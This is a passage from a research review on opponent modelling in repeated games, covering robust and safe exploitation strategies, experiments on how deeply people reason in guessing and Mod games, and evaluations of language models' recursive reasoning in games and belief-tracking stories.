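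- **Typical behaviour.** The receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers from each model and compresses them with gzip, a standard file-compression program. If the real sequence compresses much more or much less than the simulated ones, it fails the test. A sender that keeps repeating the same low offer fails because its offers compress too well.
- **Expected reward.** The receiver also simulates its total reward under each model, and rejects the model if its real total is unusually high or low.

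Suppose the sender offers 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and the receiver accepts each time. A random sender would offer a total of 0.7 or less in three rounds only 9% of the time. If the receiver rejects a model when the receiver's total reward falls in the bottom or top 10% of what that model predicts, it rules out the random sender after the third offer.

Once no model is left, the receiver refuses every remaining offer. This hurts both players, but a sender that reasons more deeply can simulate the receiver and foresee the punishment, so the threat can deter that sender. In the simulations, deceptive senders made more varied offers and kept the receiver's total within the permitted range for as long as doing so benefited them. In one configuration, the ratio of the sender's income to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

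The receiver sometimes earns less. Against the less demanding of the two deceptive senders, the best settings raised its average reward from 0.1 to 0.2 a round. Against the more demanding one, most settings ended the bargaining so early that the receiver earned less than 0.1. Against a truly random sender, even lenient settings cut its reward from 0.5 to about 0.4. A receiver that cares only about its own reward would therefore need to meet deceivers at least about as often as random senders to benefit.

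False alarms are common because the receiver repeats the tests every round and never reinstates a rejected model. A test that wrongly rejects 5% of honest players in a single round would reject 46% of them over 12 independent rounds. The rounds here aren't independent, but with strict settings the receiver wrongly rejected random senders almost every time.

In a zero-sum game, the agent has a simpler fallback, which is to play its minimax policy, the one with the best guaranteed payoff. In the game with two payoff tables, the first-order row player notices that the column player chooses right far more often than a zero-order player would. It stops bluffing and plays top in the first table, a move that never yields less than zero. The second-order column player then switches to middle, and the row player's payoff rises from −2 to 0 per round.

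Bayes-ToMoP also changes its behaviour when its predictions fail, but it falls back on zero-order play, which an opponent that reasons more deeply can predict as well. A minimax policy leaves such an opponent nothing to exploit, but it also gives up any chance of exploiting a weaker one. That is a large loss if the agent has wrongly concluded that its opponent reasons more deeply.

### Limiting the loss from a wrong prediction

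An agent can limit its losses before it sees any sign of manipulation. Suppose it wins a point if its prediction is right, which happens with probability $p$, and loses a point otherwise. Acting on the prediction earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average, while random play earns zero, so acting on the prediction is better only if $p$ is above one half. If the agent acts on the prediction with probability $q$ and otherwise plays at random, it earns $q(2p-1)$ on average, so its expected loss can't exceed $q$ even against an opponent that anticipates every prediction.

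*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) proposed a better compromise than this simple mixture, called a restricted Nash response. It is the agent's equilibrium strategy in a modified game where the opponent must follow the predicted strategy with probability $p$ and can play any strategy the rest of the time.

If the agent predicts that its rock-paper-scissors opponent will play rock, the responses are:

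| Probability $p$ | Restricted Nash response | Average payoff if the opponent plays rock | Worst-case average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | each action equally often | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Above 2/3 | always paper | 1 | −1 |

An agent that played paper with probability one third and otherwise chose at random would risk 0.33, the same as the middle restricted Nash response, but would gain only 0.33 against rock. The restricted Nash response gains twice as much because it never plays scissors, which loses to rock. With $p$ at one half, always playing paper breaks even on average, while the middle response earns at least 0.17.

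Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy earns more against the predicted opponent without a larger worst-case loss. The idea resembles de Weerd and colleagues' integration rule, except that the weight not given to the prediction goes to the most damaging possible opponent instead of the zero-order belief.

Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player Texas hold'em poker. They built ordinary best responses and restricted Nash responses to seven programs, then played each against all seven and a program close to equilibrium. The results are in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which always folding loses 750:

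| Target program | Best response: against its target | Best response: average over all eight | Restricted Nash: against its target | Restricted Nash: average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 |
| A60 | 2170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |

The best responses won heavily against their targets but lost on average. The restricted Nash responses won between a quarter and three quarters as much against those targets, but had positive averages. The near-equilibrium program averaged 56, so a restricted Nash response aimed at the wrong opponent may be no better than equilibrium play, and its value depends on knowing when to use it. A program that learned which of four restricted Nash responses to play beat two unfamiliar competitors by more than the near-equilibrium program did. A similar program with four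 best responses did poorly against the same competitors.

Bayesian policy reuse and Bayes-ToMoP could use the same remedy by storing restricted Nash responses in their libraries instead of best responses.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted Nash response can still lose on average over a long match. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) is stricter and requires the agent's expected average payoff over the whole match to be at least the value of the game, whatever its opponent does. The value is the average payoff that equilibrium play guarantees, which is zero in rock-paper-scissors. The agent starts with equilibrium play and tracks how much it has gained above this value from the opponent's mistakes. It can then risk up to that amount by acting on a prediction.

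Suppose the opponent has a fourth action, "pass", which gives the agent a point whatever the agent plays. After one pass, the agent has a credit of 1, which it can risk by playing paper when it expects rock. If the opponent plays scissors instead, the agent's credit returns to zero and it goes back to random play.

The account must leave out luck. A random player beats rock a third of the time, but playing rock against it is not a mistake, because the average payoff is still zero. Suppose the agent played randomly, treated a lucky win as credit, and bet it on a prediction that a deeper opponent had anticipated. It would win a point a third of the time and then lose it, so its wins would no longer offset its losses, and its overall expectation would be −1/3.

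In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, this condition rules out exploitation, because no action is a mistake against random play, so the agent never builds up credit. Safe exploitation is more useful in games like poker, where a player can make mistakes that lose money even against an equilibrium strategy.

The accounting also requires the agent to know an equilibrium, which is often infeasible to compute in large games. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) extends the approach to approximate equilibria. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) replaces the usual benchmark with one called adaptation safety.

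Bayes-ToMoP uses a single number, its confidence, for both how much an agent trusts a prediction and how much it can risk losing. Damer and Gini's *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* gives each its own setting, so an agent could be 90% sure of a prediction and still refuse to risk more than a tenth of a point on it.

### The case for modelling opponents anyway

Researchers who model opponents reply that equilibrium play protects against a rival the agent may never meet. Real opponents rarely play at equilibrium, and Ganzfried (2025) objects in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* that equilibrium strategies don't use the data from repeated play. In the poker results, the near-equilibrium program won 93 per hand from A60, less than a twentieth of what the best response won. But Ganzfried also says that opponent modelling has so far had quite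 limited success in games with hidden information, so the possible gains have been hard to achieve in practice.

The regress argument shows that for any agent that always plays a best response, some opponent can beat it, but not that such opponents are common. If a fraction $f$ of opponents are one order deeper than the agent and beat it every round, and the agent beats all the others every round, it earns $1 - 2f$ a round on average. It would therefore do better than random play as long as $f$ is less than one half. If $f$ were 0.1, it would earn 0.8 a round.

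## How deeply people and language models reason about opponents

A first-order agent's performance depends on how deeply its opponents reason. Since the 1990s, economists and psychologists have used games to measure how deeply people reason about each other, and researchers have recently begun to test language models in the same games.

### Guessing games

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran an early and influential experiment with 166 people in groups of 15 to 18. Everyone in a group chose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to a target won 20 German marks, about $13. The target was half, two thirds or four thirds of the group's average, depending on the session. Each group played four rounds and saw all the guesses after each one.

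In the first round, guesses averaged 27 when the target was half the average and 37 when it was two thirds. Nobody in these sessions chose zero, the equilibrium. Nagel counted a guess as step $n$ if it was close to $50p^n$, where $p$ is the fraction that sets the target. With a target of half the average, step 1 covered guesses from 21 to 30 and step 2 those from 11 to 15. Almost half the guesses were at one of these two steps, and at most 10% went further. The best guess was about 13.5, which is at step 2, so going further would not have helped.

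Guesses then fell quickly. By the third round of the half-the-average sessions, the group medians were between 2 and 3.3. Taking two steps from the second-round average of about 11 gives a guess of 2.8, while a level-4 player who starts from 50 would guess 3.1. Nagel classified 60% of the third-round guesses as two steps from the previous average, and found no general increase in depth over the four rounds. A simple learning rule explained the changes better. People who had guessed above the target usually went further below the latest average next time, and people who had guessed below the target usually stayed closer to that average. About 73% of the adjustments fitted this rule.

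The measured depth of reasoning also depends on the model used to infer it. A guess of 14 counts as step 2 in Nagel's classification, but would suggest four steps in a cognitive hierarchy model with a mean of 1.5.

Camerer and colleagues suggested a mean of 1.5 steps of reasoning for many games, which implies that about 22% of people are at step 0, 33% at step 1, 25% at step 2 and 19% at higher steps. A first-order agent roughly corresponds to a step-2 player, so only about a fifth of people would reason more deeply than it does. However, these estimates come mainly from games that people play only once.

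Guesses that suggest shallow reasoning could also reflect doubts about other people. Someone who can work out the equilibrium may still guess 20 because they expect the others to guess high. Grosskopf and Nagel (2007), in *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior*, used two-person guessing games to separate the two explanations. With two players and a target below the average, the target is always closer to the lower number, so a player who guesses zero can't lose. Most people still did not choose zero the first time they played. Doubts about the other player can't explain this, so at least some people must have failed to work out the best choice.

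### The Mod game

The Mod game is a larger version of rock-paper-scissors. Players choose a number from 1 to 24 and gain a point for each rival whose number is exactly one lower, with 1 beating 24. In equilibrium, everyone chooses at random. Frey and Goldstone, who introduced the game, had groups play it for 100 rounds. The numbers looked almost random, but people usually chose a number 0 to 4 above their previous one, and rarely one that was 7 to 21 above it. They could ask the computer for a random number, but did so for only 9% of their choices.

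De Weerd and colleagues simulated groups of five agents in this game. Zero-order agents almost always moved up by one, and first-order agents kept alternating between larger and smaller steps. Second-order and third-order agents moved up by as much as 3 or 4 and tended to repeat the size of their last step, as people did. De Weerd and colleagues concluded that people played most like agents with at least second-order theory of mind. However, they based this on the overall pattern of results and did not fit the model to individual players. Their agents also varied less than people did.

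Veltman, de Weerd and Verbrugge, in *Training the use of theory of mind using artificial agents*, fit individual choices. Sixteen students played a two-player version against four agents, for 40 rounds each in two blocks of 20. One agent switched randomly between first-, second- and third-order play. The experimenters estimated what share of the students used each of eight strategies: theory of mind of orders 0 to 4, and three simple rules based on the previous round.

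| Agent's order | Students' median wins out of 20 | Agent's median wins out of 20 | Students' average response time | Strategies that best explained the students' choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 | 0 | 3.7 seconds | second-order (26%), first-order (22%) |
| Second | 5 | 3 | 5.7 seconds | first-, second- and third-order |
| Third | 3 | 2 | 6.7 seconds | third-order (23%), fourth-order (21%) |
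| Random each round | 1 | 1 | 4.8 seconds | two of the simple rules (over 20% each) |

A player who chose at random would win slightly less than one round in 20. The students did much better against every agent with a fixed order, and their estimated depth of reasoning rose with the agent's. But the experimenters had explained theory of mind to them and told them the order of each fixed-order agent, so the results probably overstate how deeply people reason without prompting. With 16 people and eight candidate strategies, the estimated share of people using each one is also very uncertain.

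The same research group had found less evidence of deep reasoning in matching pennies, a two-action game in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. Many children and adults seemed to use theory of mind, but many others seemed only to react to the previous round. Veltman and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Adults in matching pennies had only 1.3 seconds to choose, and a choice between two actions reveals much less about an opponent's strategy than a choice among 24.

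### People against k-ToM agents

People's beliefs about their opponent can matter as much as how well they reason. *The Social Bayesian Brain* analysed 26 people who played the same two-action game under two descriptions. They were told they were either looking for another player in a game of hide and seek or choosing between two slot machines in a casino. In both cases, they actually played 60-round matches against 0-ToM, 1-ToM and 2-ToM agents, and against a program that ignored their choices and favoured one option 65% of the time.

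Counting each correct choice as 1 and each wrong choice as −1, people finished an average of 1.79 points ahead in hide and seek and 1.28 points behind in the casino. Both results differed significantly from zero, but the success rates, 51.5% and 48.9%, were close to 50%. The description made the most difference against the 1-ToM agent and none against the program that ignored people's choices, which suggests that people weren't simply trying harder in hide and seek. However, everyone played hide and seek first, so tiredness may have contributed to the casino losses.

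The experimenters also compared 13 models of how people chose. Models with theory of mind fitted best in hide and seek, and models without it fitted best in the casino. Among the Bayesian theory-of-mind models, 2-ToM was about twice as common as 1-ToM, and 3-ToM was negligible.

A first-order agent would lose a third of a point per round on average if two thirds of its opponents were second-order and beat it in every round, and it won all its other rounds. The actual scores suggest a much smaller danger. People who fitted the 2-ToM model still made many unpredictable choices, and as a group they barely beat the agents they faced. Their results in the casino also suggest that people may not reason about an opponent's beliefs at all if they think they are facing a machine.

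### Different reasoning, same moves

All of these estimates rely on inferring thoughts from moves, but very different thoughts can lead to the same move. Suppose an agent in the Mod game played 21 two rounds ago and 23 in the last round, when a person beat it by playing 24.

| How the person chooses | Reasoning | Next number |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Add two to my last number | 2 |
| Zero-order learning about changes | The agent went up by two, so it will play 1 | 2 |
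| First-order | The agent expects me to repeat 24, so it will play 1 | 2 |
| Second-order | The agent thinks I expect it to repeat 23, so it expects 24 from me and will play 1 | 2 |

If the agent does play 1, the person wins again and all four explanations still agree. A loss can distinguish some of them. If the person had played 5 and the agent 10, a second-order player would expect the agent to play 12 and would choose 13. A first-order player would choose 7, as would someone with the habit. A first-order player who responds to the latest move and trusts the resulting prediction always adds two to their own last number, so no sequence of moves can distinguish this player from someone with the habit.

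This ambiguity affects the results of Veltman and colleagues. Against the first-order agent, all 16 students went up by two more often than by any other amount. The statistical method still favoured theory of mind over the habit of adding a fixed number, because of how the models treated the students' other choices. The habit model gave the other 23 numbers equal probability, while the theory-of-mind models predicted a nearby number. Students did tend to pick nearby numbers, but someone with a slightly imprecise habit might do the same, and none of the eight strategies allowed for that.

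The students changed their play when the agent changed. Against the third-order agent, more of them favoured going up by four than by any other amount. This is evidence against a single fixed habit, but they could have learned by trial and error which step size worked. How people picture the game also matters. Veltman and colleagues note that a zero-order player who predicts step sizes behaves much like a first-order player who predicts numbers. The experiment displayed the numbers in a circle, which may have encouraged people to think about step sizes.

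The statistical method correctly identified the order of the experimenters' own agents and, in earlier work, the orders of k-ToM agents. But people may be using a strategy that isn't among those the method tests for.

### Language models in repeated games

Language models can play the same games if researchers describe the rules and past moves in text. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong et al., 2026) compared 251 people with 2,099 runs of models from four families. In one game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. Both people and models played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that anticipated how the employee would react to its choices. In some runs, the researchers prompted the model to predict the employer's choice before making its own.

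| Model | Average payoff with the ordinary prompt | Average payoff with the prediction prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | – |

The 67 people in this game scored between GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 with the prediction prompt, and did not differ significantly from either. The model that best explained people's choices included a belief about how their own moves influenced the employer. Sohail and colleagues call this a second-order belief, but it is first-order in this report's numbering.

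Payoffs sometimes improved even when predictions were poor. With the prediction prompt, GPT-4.1 correctly predicted the employer's choice more often than chance, DeepSeek did no better than chance, and Gemini did worse. Yet Gemini's payoff rose by more than half. Groups that changed their choice more often also tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped partly by making Gemini less repetitive.

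Sohail and colleagues also used rock-paper-scissors to test whether players adjust to their opponent. They had 184 people and at least 188 runs each of GPT-5 and DeepSeek play 40 rounds against programs at three levels of reasoning. To keep the models from relying on familiar associations with the game, the experimenters replaced the names of the moves with letters. GPT-5 adapted its depth of reasoning to the opponent and outperformed the people. This is the most direct evidence that a language model can reason recursively in a competitive game, although the experimenters still had to infer the reasoning from the moves. They collected the model data between August and October 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

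Smaller models seem much less flexible. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters in a guessing game and a game about contributing to a shared fund. Up to 14 billion parameters, larger models generally played at higher levels in the guessing game, but the 32-billion-parameter model settled on a constant guess. The paper found no evidence that the models changed their level between rounds. It argues that they recall a level of reasoning associated with that kind of game instead of working one out from the other players' moves. Nagel's participants also kept to roughly the same number of reasoning steps, but they updated their starting point after each round.

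Matches against an opponent that follows a simple rule can't show whether a model uses first-order beliefs. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), for example, had six language models play 50-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against each other and against two bots that followed fixed rules 80% of the time. A model could beat these bots by learning their rules, without attributing any beliefs to them.

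*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* uses a more informative design, with opponents at levels 0 to 9. The prompt either describes how deeply the opponent reasons or shows only the opponent's past moves, so that the model has to infer the level. One of the four games is the 11–20 game. Each player asks for an amount from 11 to 20 and receives it, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other player. In the standard version, a level-0 player asks for 20, a level-1 player for 19, and so on, so levels 0 to 9 all make different requests. The experimenters also have another language model extract the values stated in the written reasoning, without showing it the opponent's level or the final move. These values are a second source of evidence, though a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it chose its move.

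### Nested beliefs in stories

Language models can do very well on written questions about nested beliefs. The Hi-ToM benchmark consists of short stories in which characters enter and leave rooms, move objects and tell each other things, some of them false. A first-order question might be where Elizabeth thinks an object is, and a third-order question might be where Elizabeth thinks Isabella thinks Jacob thinks it is.

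*Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced RecToM, a method that answers such questions one character at a time. It first turns the story into a list of events and the resulting facts. It then removes what Elizabeth could not have observed and assumes that she keeps her earlier beliefs until she learns something new. It constructs Isabella's version of events from Elizabeth's, and Jacob's from Isabella's. Finally, it looks up where the object is in Jacob's version.

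With this method, GPT-5.4 answered all 400 test questions correctly, including 80 fourth-order ones. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, it answered 78% of all questions correctly, but only 60% of the second-order ones. When Lei and colleagues replaced the method's explicit list of facts with a running list of observed events, accuracy fell to 93%.

These results show that a model can track nested beliefs when a story supplies the evidence and the task specifies who can observe what. In a repeated game, a player must instead infer the opponent's beliefs from moves that may have several explanations, then predict the next move and choose a response. A model could answer every Hi-ToM question correctly and still play rock-paper-scissors by copying the move that won the previous round. To find out whether it uses nested beliefs in play, researchers would have to test it against opponents that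 exploit such simple rules.
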